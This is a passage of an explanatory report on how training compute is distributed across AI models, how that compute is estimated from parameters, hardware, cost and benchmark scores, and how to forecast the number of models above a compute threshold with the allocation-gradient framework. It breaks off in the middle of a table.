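# How training compute is distributed across AI models, and how to forecast the number above a given level

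## What training compute measures, and what it means for a few runs to dominate

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic a computer does to train an AI model. A model is a large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Researchers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute with public databases of AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Many useful models were trained with a thousandth of that or less.

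An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A training run is the computation that produces one released base model, and later variants of that model do not count as new runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out as six models, a base version and an "instruct" version at each of three sizes, so it counts as three runs. In this report, the frontier is the largest run known at a given date. Epoch AI applies the word to models that ranked in the top ten by compute when they came out, while the growth figure on its *Trends in AI* dashboard follows the top five.

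FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, which appears on chip specifications, measures speed. Confusing the two is a common cause of large errors. A smaller error can come from how a source counts a multiply-add, a multiplication followed immediately by an addition, which makes up most of the work in a neural network. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page counts it as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers quote speeds, and a source that counts it as one will report half the total. The EU's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the AI Act, covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" but doesn't specify how to count a multiply-add.

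### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute from only the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, D.

Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the factor of six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, each of the model's N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. If the developer runs the same data through the model more than once, its tokens count each time.

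Llama 3.1 405B makes a good worked example because Meta published both inputs. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is also 3.8 × 10^25.

The rule ignores part of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each token to earlier ones. This part grows with the length of text the model reads at once. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it adds a fraction equal to the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it), which is small for wide models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, also leaves attention out of its compute table because it typically takes less than 10% of the total. Mixture-of-experts models need a bigger correction.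 They use only some of their parameters on any one token, so N has to be the number of active parameters, and using the full count can inflate the estimate several times over. Many developers no longer publish N or D, so researchers have to infer their models' training compute from hardware or test scores.

Training compute in this sense is also a small part of what a company's researchers use. They also use compute for trial runs, synthetic data and models the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimated 12% and 23% over slightly later periods. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP may be somewhat higher because experiments tend to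 use chips less efficiently than final runs do. A distribution of training compute across released models therefore leaves out most of the compute used for research and development.

### Why the axis is logarithmic

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to small open models. Sarvam-1, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, comes to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. SmolLM3-3B comes to 1.9 × 10^23 and Qwen3-8B to 1.7 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B therefore used about 20 times as much compute as Qwen3-8B and 800 times as much as Sarvam-1. Grok 4 used about 10,000 times as much as Sarvam-1.

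If training compute were marked on a one-meter ruler, with zero at one end and Grok 4 at the other, Llama 3.1 405B would be less than 8 centimeters from zero, Qwen3-8B about 3 millimeters, and Sarvam-1 a tenth of a millimeter. Nearly every model ever released would be crowded together near zero. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same length, which spreads these models out enough to tell them apart. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses logarithmic scales for both axes of its main plot, with model size along the bottom and share of compute up the side, because both span several orders of magnitude. Growth is also easier to read on a logarithmic axis, where the fivefold yearly increase that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models is a steady step of 0.7 orders of magnitude.

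The logarithmic axis obscures how much more compute the larger models used. Suppose a chart of model counts has two bars of equal height, one at 10^23 FLOP and one at 10^25. Both represent the same number of models, but the models in the second bar used a hundred times as much compute.

### Two questions about one distribution

Any level of compute can be described by how many models lie there and by how much of the year's compute they used. People often confuse the two, but a level can contain most of the models and little of the compute. For example, suppose a year has 44 models: one uses 100 units of compute, three use 30 each, ten use 3 each, and thirty use 0.3 each. The total of 44 is realistic, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts 44 notable base models from 2023 with a known compute figure.

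| Compute per run | Runs | Share of models | Total compute | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2% | 100 | 44% |
| 30 | 3 | 7% | 90 | 39% |
| 3 | 10 | 23% | 30 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 68% | 9 | 4% |
| All | 44 | 100% | 229 | 100% |

The top four runs use 190 of this year's 229 units, or 83%, and the largest alone uses 44%. More than two thirds of the models are in the bottom row, and those thirty together use less than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. The mean of 5.2 units per run is not much help here, since no run is anywhere near that size. The median is 0.3 units.

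A near-frontier model is one that used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The toy year has three of these besides the largest run itself. The largest model share, L, is the largest run's compute divided by the compute of all models released that year, which is 0.44 in the toy year. L varies widely between real years. Kumar and Manning estimate it at 0.46 for 2020, when the largest run was GPT-3, and at 0.15 for 2022. They also estimate that models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the compute in 2023.

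Missing data affects measures of concentration and counts of models differently. Suppose the toy year's data had left out thirty runs of 0.3 units each. Adding them raises the number of models from 44 to 74 but lowers the top four's share of compute only from 83% to 80%. If the data had instead left out one run of 100 units, adding it would raise the count only to 45, but it would increase total compute by 44% and lower L from 0.44 to 0.30. Measuring concentration therefore requires finding every large run, while missing some small ones matters little. The reverse is true of counting models above a low threshold.

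### Why runs are so unequal

Cost is the obvious reason that very large training runs are rare. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and large runs achieve perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 27 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for a close relative of the H100, so the run would cost $40 million to $80 million. At the same prices, Sarvam-1 would cost $50,000 to $100,000, which a university department or a startup could afford, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $500 million to $1 billion. These rough estimates use published inputs and exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

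A developer that can afford a large run also needs enough chips in one place, or at least working together. Training for longer can only partly make up for having fewer chips. Epoch AI takes about 100 days as typical for the largest runs and about nine months as the longest that makes sense. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take four years on 10,000 H100s, and finishing it in 100 days would take nearly 150,000 of them. Few organizations have that many. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of the leading labs rent from them. The gap between countries is also wide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest one known, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

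Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as compute rises. With model size and data well chosen, loss varies as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts it by about 11%. That seems a small gain for so much more compute, and Meta's results show the same flattening. On MATH, a test of competition mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 51.9, the 70-billion one 68.0 and the 405-billion one 73.8. The last step took about six times the compute and raised the score by about six points. Companies most likely spend the money anyway because the best model attracts customers and attention out of proportion to its lead, although none of these figures test that directly. They can also use their largest model internally, as Meta did when it used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the two smaller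 ones.

Developers who can afford large runs also train small models, because a small model costs less each time someone uses it. Meta trained its smaller Llamas for far longer than was efficient on training cost alone, because the extra training improved performance at the same running cost. The result is a steep distribution of compute within a single company. The 6 × N × D rule gives 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the three sizes, assuming 15 trillion tokens for each of the smaller two, and the largest accounts for 84% of the total.

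### Who needs the counts

Regulators have the most direct need for estimates of how many models lie above a given level, because some laws attach duties to models above a set number of FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives practical reasons for using compute: a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing the model, and it correlates with both cost and capability. The study adds that the link to capability is weakening as developers gain more from methods that use compute while the model is answering. It recommends using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which requires some idea of how many models lie above each level.

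The number of models above a threshold can change quickly. In the toy year, four models exceed a threshold of 10 units. If every run the next year is five times larger, and nothing else changes, fourteen of that year's models exceed it, because the ten runs of 3 units have become runs of 15. Kumar and Manning warn that a government that fails to anticipate this may have too few staff to enforce its rules, or may burden far more developers than it intended. The groups that test models for dangerous abilities face a similar staffing problem, because their workload depends on how many models need testing, which is hard to estimate from the models' total compute.

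Forecasters use the same figures to judge how far ahead the leaders are and how many rivals they have. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, which depends only on the largest run. L is more informative about competition. Kumar and Manning point out that if the largest run takes half of a year's training compute, at most two developers can be working at that scale, while a share of 5% allows up to twenty.

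## Collecting the data: which models are counted and how their compute is estimated

Both published methods for forecasting model counts start from Epoch AI's database of AI models, which goes back to 1950. In late November 2026 it held 3,731 models, according to Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to its fields. Only 1,429, or 38%, had a training compute figure. The inputs needed to calculate it were often missing too. The parameter count was listed for 64% of entries, the number of chips for 23%, and the training time for 15%.

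Most analyses use a subset that Epoch AI calls notable models. Our World in Data, a research publication that charts the database, put their number at 1,102 on December 2, 2026. About half had no compute figure. To be notable, a model has to meet at least one of the criteria on Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater
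- more than a million monthly users
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognized benchmark (a standard test)
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- comparable notability in the judgment of Epoch AI's staff

These criteria have changed. When Kumar and Manning made their forecast in April 2025, 1,000 citations were enough and the cost threshold was a fixed $1 million. Epoch AI's FAQ still gave the lower citation figure in July 2026. Comparing an old forecast with a new copy of the database requires checking that both use the same definition, since a stricter threshold can lower the count without any change in what developers release.

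The 1% rule sets the cost threshold relative to the most expensive model, so the threshold rises with the frontier. A model that costs about as much per FLOP as the most expensive one meets the threshold only if it uses at least about 1% of that model's compute. Smaller models need citations, users or a record score to be included. The notable data may therefore become sparse about two orders of magnitude below the frontier, even if developers train many models at that scale.

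When a developer releases a model in several sizes, Epoch AI also prefers to list the one that used the most compute, and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. The three training runs behind Llama 3.1 could therefore appear as a single entry.

Epoch AI finds models through news monitoring, literature reviews, leaderboards and a weekly automated web search. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe an especially thorough search for models above 10^23 FLOP. They checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 entries on Papers With Code, a catalog of machine learning research. They also checked models with at least a billion parameters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and searched the web in 15 languages besides English. The Chinese searches turned up many models they hadn't known about. They found 81 models whose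 compute they could estimate, and another 86 that might have passed 10^23 FLOP but had no confirmed training details.

### From published totals to inferred ones

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists five sources for the compute figures: the developer's report, hardware, cost, benchmark scores and a count of operations. A developer's report needs the fewest assumptions. Inflection AI, for example, reported 10^25 FLOP when it announced its model Inflection-2.

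When no total is reported, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, usually with the 6 × N × D rule for language models. The rule can be inaccurate because it ignores details of a model's design. For the original transformer of 2017, which had about 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, the rule gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers. The model looks these up without doing arithmetic, and leaving them out of N lowers the rule's estimate to 6.8 × 10^18.

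The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 30% and a 16-bit number format, for which the V100's peak is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s:

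2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Utilization in large runs is typically 30–50%, so guessing it adds a modest error. The hardware method and the operation count can agree closely when the inputs are good. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%.

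Hardware estimates are much less precise when a developer discloses only some of the inputs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Suppose nothing else is known, and the run could have lasted 60 to 120 days, at 30–50% utilization, in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. On an H100, 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast, so the highest combination of these values gives nearly seven times as much compute as the lowest. Epoch AI's estimate, as Our World in Data reports it, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest in the database and nearly twice the figure for Grok 4.

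If only the cost of training is public, researchers divide it by a price per chip-hour to get chip-hours, then convert those to FLOP. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute this way, using the cloud company Scaleway's prices, and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Public statements about cost are often vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25.

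### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a language model's training, the model's test scores can still give a rough idea of its training compute, because models trained with more compute generally score higher. Epoch AI first collects the scores of models with known compute on benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid of score against training compute, an S-shaped curve that is flat for the weakest models, steep in the middle and flat again near the maximum score. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate.

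The curve flattens near the maximum score, where two models a point apart can differ several times over in compute. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved is therefore little help in comparing their compute.

Better training methods are probably a bigger problem. Developers keep learning how to get the same score from less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still didn't apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because the estimate would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering and so may score higher than their training compute alone would allow.

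Epoch AI checked the method with a leave-one-out test. It set aside a model with known compute, fitted the curves to the remaining models, and then estimated the omitted model's compute from its scores. It also set aside the whole Llama 3 family at once. The last column here is calculated from the published figures.

| Model set aside | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
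| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
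| Llama 3 family: 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. This is accurate enough to place a model roughly on a logarithmic axis, but often not to decide which side of a threshold it falls on. Five of the models in the test used less than 10^25 FLOP, and the method puts two of them, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, above that level. Seven estimates are too few to show that the method generally overestimates compute. They also come only from models with published training details, which may differ from the closed models the method is for.

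Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are no use for studying how scores depend on compute, because making them requires assuming that relationship. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that users can filter these estimates out.

### How large the errors can be

Epoch AI gives its entries confidence labels that correspond to 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude. A Speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP therefore has a 90% interval from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

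*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, 2026) warns that indirect estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. That is true of the Speculative estimates but too pessimistic about the rest. Estimates from published parameter and token counts are also indirect, but they are usually much more accurate. The warning is compatible with the leave-one-out result, because 2.2 is an average error on well-documented language models, while 30 is roughly the edge of the interval for entries that may rest on leaks or guesses about hardware.

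Random errors in compute estimates can inflate the count of models above a high threshold. Large runs are rarer than small ones, so there are usually more models just below the threshold than just above it. Suppose ten models are slightly below the threshold and five are slightly above, and errors move a fifth of each group across it. Two models move up and one moves down, so the count is one too high.

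### The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025

Counting models can involve a lot of guesswork. In mid-2025, Epoch AI compiled a list by reviewing all recent releases from seven companies with enough hardware for very large training runs (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance), then using leaderboards and download figures to look for models from other developers. Its researchers found 33 models that they thought had used at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that they thought were below that level but couldn't confidently rule out. The numbers in this table are tallies of the labels on that list.

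| Epoch AI's assessment | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok-3 |
| Low-precision | 14 | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Speculative, with an estimate | 2 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Speculative, with no estimate | 8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora |
| Probably below, but undecided | 22 | Kling, Seedance |

Ten of the 33 are speculative, and eight of those have no compute figure. Epoch AI included these eight because of how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had. For example, OpenAI's video model Sora is on the list because people preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had the resources for a larger run. The count is 9 models with only the high-precision entries, 23 with the low-precision ones added, and 55 with everything, including the undecided cases.

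Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a small revision could remove them from the count. One is Inflection-2.5. Inflection AI reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute to train it, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which had used 10^25 FLOP.

The labels on this list also don't match those in the database. GPT-4's compute estimate is labeled low-precision here, but Epoch AI elsewhere uses it as an example of a Speculative estimate.

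### Which models are missing

Coverage of small models is poor. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were likely above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had compute estimates. Counting only notable models with compute estimates would therefore have found about a quarter of the 324. For this reason, Kumar and Manning treat their median forecasts as closer to lower bounds, especially for levels far below the frontier. Even 324 is a minimum, because some models are never publicly identified. Rahman and colleagues mention security software and business chatbots whose makers don't disclose what model they use, as well as models that companies may keep secret.

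Any copy of the database undercounts recent models, especially small ones, because some models are added late. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent models within days of release, but others can take months. Small models may also take time to qualify as notable, since they need to gain citations or users, whereas a very expensive model qualifies immediately. In its May 2025 report, Epoch AI noted that the yearly number of notable models with known compute had fallen slightly since 2021. It attributed this mostly to incomplete data, but allowed that part of the fall might be real.

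A trend fitted through the latest year therefore tends to understate growth in the number of models. Kumar and Manning avoided this by leaving out 2024 and using only the 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Another option is to use archived copies of the database to compare each year's count at the same point after the year ended, for example six months.

Forecasters can no longer safely assume that the data cover even the top of the distribution well. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that none of the leading models on Our World in Data's timeline has a compute figure from its developer, and that almost all of those from the past year have no estimate either. Any count above a high threshold is therefore likely to be too low, which also makes past forecasts harder to score.

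The effect on measured concentration is harder to predict because it depends on the size of the missing runs. In the toy year from the previous section, adding a missing run the same size as the largest lowered L. If the missing run had used 500 units instead of 100, it would be the new frontier, and L would rise from 0.44 to 0.69. The number of near-frontier models, not counting the largest run, would fall from three to one.

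### Base models and variants

A count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI counts new training runs in its forecast. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model. They would be two models in a count of released variants.

Counting base models is more practical, since nobody can keep track of every fine-tuned version. It also avoids counting the same compute twice. The database's figure for a fine-tuned model includes the compute of the base model, so if a base run used 100 units and fine-tuning used 5, the two entries are 100 and 105. They add up to 205 units, although the developer used only 105. Epoch AI records a base model for 709 entries, which lets users remove the overlap before adding up compute.

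But a team that tests models for dangerous abilities would probably want to test both V3 and its variant R1, since further training can change what a model does. Regulators may use another definition, and could treat a heavily modified model as a new one.

The rule is also hard to apply when developers don't disclose which base model they used. Epoch AI says its list of 33 models doesn't count variants separately, but the list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI thought o1 and o3 were likely built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the list counts one training run three times.

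### The case for publishing the figures

Developers could fix many of these problems by publishing their compute figures. In December 2026, Bachler and two coauthors argued that AI companies should have to do so. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both spoken in favor of transparency that September. The companies already have the figures, which Ritchie says they need for regulatory reporting.

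According to the article, the figures are useful mainly for finding out how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Chip factories and power supplies take years to build, which could slow progress that depends on compute. Progress from better methods doesn't face the same limits, so it could be much faster and leave governments less time to react.

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks machine learning researchers to publish how much compute they use, and adds that the figures would give regulators a concrete basis for rules. Rahman and colleagues repeated the request in 2024. By May 2025, Epoch AI was reporting that frontier developers had become less open about training details.

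In a reader comment on Ritchie's article, Kevin Lacker objected that companies report FLOP differently and wouldn't produce a consistent statistic. This is a real problem, since companies may count multiply-adds differently and may or may not include fine-tuning. But the multiply-add convention changes a total by at most a factor of two, much less than the factor of 31 for a Speculative estimate. Companies could remove most of the ambiguity by stating what they counted, ideally along with the parameters, tokens and chip-hours.

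Lacker also pointed out that a FLOP on an older Nvidia A100 chip isn't equivalent to one on a newer Nvidia NVL72 system. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for number format, so it counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one even if the 16-bit operation contributes less to training. Two models with equal FLOP may therefore have received different amounts of useful training. Publishing the number format would help researchers account for this difference.

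## Measuring concentration in a single year

Kumar and Manning measure concentration with a cumulative share plot. The curve shows the share of the year's training compute that went to models of a given size or smaller. In 2021, for example, models of 10^22 FLOP or less used about 1% of the total, and models of 10^21 FLOP or less used about 0.1%.

The curve plots the running total of compute, from the year's smallest model to its largest, as a share of the year's total. In the toy year from the first section, the thirty smallest runs used 9 of the 229 units, so the curve starts at 3.9% for a model size of 0.3 units. It rises to 17% at 3 units, 56% at 30 units and 100% at 100 units.

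The largest run grows from year to year, which would shift the whole curve to the right. Kumar and Manning remove this shift by dividing each model's training compute by that of the year's largest run. The result, x, is 1 for the largest run and 0.01 for a model with a hundredth of its compute. The curve is close to a straight line in every year from 2017 to 2023 when both axes are logarithmic.

### The allocation gradient

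Write A(x) for the share of compute that models of relative size x or smaller used. A straight line on logarithmic axes means

log A(x) = k × log x + b

where k is the slope and b is the height of the line at x = 1. Every model released that year is either the largest or smaller than the largest, so A(1) has to be 100%, or 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which makes b zero too. The line must therefore pass through the point (1, 1), and the equation becomes

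A(x) = x^k

Kumar and Manning call k the allocation gradient. It determines how compute divides among size classes. Take three relative sizes, m, 10m and 100m. The models between m and 10m use

(10m)^k − m^k = (10^k − 1) × m^k

and the models between 10m and 100m use

(100m)^k − (10m)^k = 10^k × (10^k − 1) × m^k

A class of models ten times larger gets 10^k times as much compute in total, anywhere on the line. When k = 1, the factor is ten. The yearly values of k from 2017 to 2023 were spread fairly evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, which correspond to factors of 7.9 and 12.6.

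The models within one order of magnitude of the largest run use a fraction 1 − 10^(−k) of the compute, which is 87% for k = 0.9, 90% for k = 1 and 92% for k = 1.1.

The toy year has a much lower gradient. Its curve is at 17% when x is 0.03, and log 0.17 divided by log 0.03 is 0.51. The other two points below x = 1 give 0.56 and 0.48. So k is about 0.5, although the top four runs use 83% of the compute. The toy year has many more small runs per large run than the data for real years.

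The real curve is a staircase with one step for each model, which the fitted line smooths out. The last step is the largest run, which used 37% of the year's compute in 2023, so the real curve was at 63% just below x = 1, where the line is already close to 100%. The line is useful over several orders of magnitude, but it describes the few largest runs poorly.

### The 2023 figures

The largest training run of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the year's models used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Kumar and Manning divide that total into size classes. The last column shows each class's share of the total, calculated here from their compute figures.

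| Distance below Gemini Ultra | Model size (FLOP) | Compute used (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 order of magnitude | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 | 1.22 × 10^26 | 90% |
| 1 to 2 orders | 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 | 1.16 × 10^25 | 8.6% |
| 2 to 3 orders | 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 | 1.36 × 10^24 | 1.0% |
| 3 to 4 orders | 5 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 | 1.43 × 10^23 | 0.11% |
| 4 to 5 orders | 5 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^21 | 1.51 × 10^22 | 0.011% |

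The bottom three rows here differ from the paper's, which are printed as 0.010%, 0.0010% and 0.00011%. Those are fractions with a percent sign added, so they are a hundred times too small. The paper's text also gives the share of models at or below 10^23 FLOP as just under 10%, but the compute figures imply about 0.2%. The share reaches 10% only at around 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

From the top down, each class has 10.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 9.5 times as much compute as the next. These ratios correspond to gradients of 1.02, 0.93, 0.98 and 0.98. The last two are so similar that Kumar and Manning probably read the lower classes off the fitted line instead of adding up individual models. If so, the table isn't evidence that the line fits.

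The second number needed to describe a year is the largest model share, L. For 2023 it was

L = (5 × 10^25) / (1.35 × 10^26) = 0.37

The inverse, 1/L, is the year's total compute divided by the compute of the largest run. All the models of 2023 together used 2.7 times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, the largest run that year.

L is very sensitive to the compute estimate for a single model. If Gemini Ultra had used twice as much compute as estimated and the other estimates were right, L would be 0.54. If it had used half as much, L would be 0.23. Both errors are within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for even its most confident estimates.

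### From shares of compute to numbers of models

The plot shows how much compute each size class used, but a regulator usually wants to know how many models each class contains. Kumar and Manning get these counts by simulation, drawing models at random from each class until the models use up its share of compute. Their assumptions also lead to a formula for the counts, which the paper doesn't write out.

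Let T be the year's total compute. The models with relative sizes in a narrow range, from x to x + dx, use the slope of x^k times the width of the range, or k × x^(k−1) × dx, as a share of T. Each of these models uses x times the largest run, which is x × L × T. Dividing the compute in the range by the compute per model gives the number of models:

number of models between x and x + dx = (k/L) × x^(k−2) × dx

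With k = 1 this is dx/(L × x), and adding it up between any two sizes gives a simple rule:

number of models between two sizes = ln(larger size / smaller size) / L

where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, every order of magnitude contains 2.3/L models. There are as many models between a tenth of the largest run and the largest run as there are between a thousandth and a hundredth. The same rule gives the size of a model from its rank. About r models are larger than x when ln(1/x)/L = r, so the model of rank r has about e^(−L × r) of the largest run's compute.

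| L | Models per order of magnitude | Size of 10th-ranked model, relative to the largest | Size of 20th-ranked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46 | 61% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

The three values of L span the range that Kumar and Manning consider plausible. At L = 0.05 the twentieth-largest model is more than a third the size of the largest, while at L = 0.5 the tenth-largest is less than a hundredth the size of the largest. The share of compute in each class is the same in both cases because k is 1 in both, so a plot of compute shares alone cannot show how many models are near the frontier.

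Kumar and Manning work through a similar example and get 56 models per class at L = 0.05 and 5 at L = 0.5. They get 56 rather than 46 because they divide each class's compute by the geometric mean of the class's lower and upper size limits, which is about 32% of the upper limit. When models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is 39% of the upper limit, so the same compute trains fewer of them.

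The formula treats the number of models as continuous, so it gives too many when L is large. A list of separate runs lies exactly on the k = 1 line if each run is 1 − L times the size of the next larger one. With L = 0.5, the runs would be 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, for a total of 200. The runs of size 25 or less add up to 50, which is a quarter of the total, and 25 is a quarter of the largest run. This list has 3.3 models per order of magnitude, and its tenth model is 0.2% of the size of the largest. The formula gives 4.6 models and 0.7%. At L = 0.05, the difference is only about 2%, with 45 models per order of magnitude in the list and 46 from the formula.

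### How the gradient fills the lower classes

When k isn't 1, the number of models larger than a relative size x is

k × (x^(k−1) − 1) / (L × (1 − k))

and each class has 10^(1−k) times as many models as the class above it. If k is below 1, the classes get fuller toward the bottom, and if k is above 1 they get emptier. These are the counts for L = 0.2:

| k | Share of compute in top class | Within 1 order of magnitude | 1 to 2 orders | 2 to 3 orders | 3 to 4 orders |
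|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 92% | 11 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 12 | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 11 | 34 | 108 | 342 |

With k = 0.5, 342 models fall between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the largest run's compute, about thirty times as many as with k = 1. They still use only 2.2% of the total compute. Because each small model uses so little, a small error in the compute share at the bottom of the plot becomes a large error in the count.

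The top class has between 2.2/L and 2.3/L models for every k in the table, so someone who only needs the number of near-frontier models can set k to 1 and focus on estimating L. Counting models above a level two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier also requires a good estimate of k.

### Comparing the formula with real counts

Kumar and Manning also report how many models in their data exceeded various compute levels, so we can check the formula against their counts. These counts are cumulative, so we subtract the 2022 count from the 2023 count to get the models new in 2023. There were 4 above 10^25 FLOP, 11 above 10^24 and 25 above 10^23. The predictions here use L = 0.37.

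| Level (FLOP) | Size relative to Gemini Ultra | Models new in 2023 | Formula, k = 1 | Formula, k = 0.9 | Formula, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
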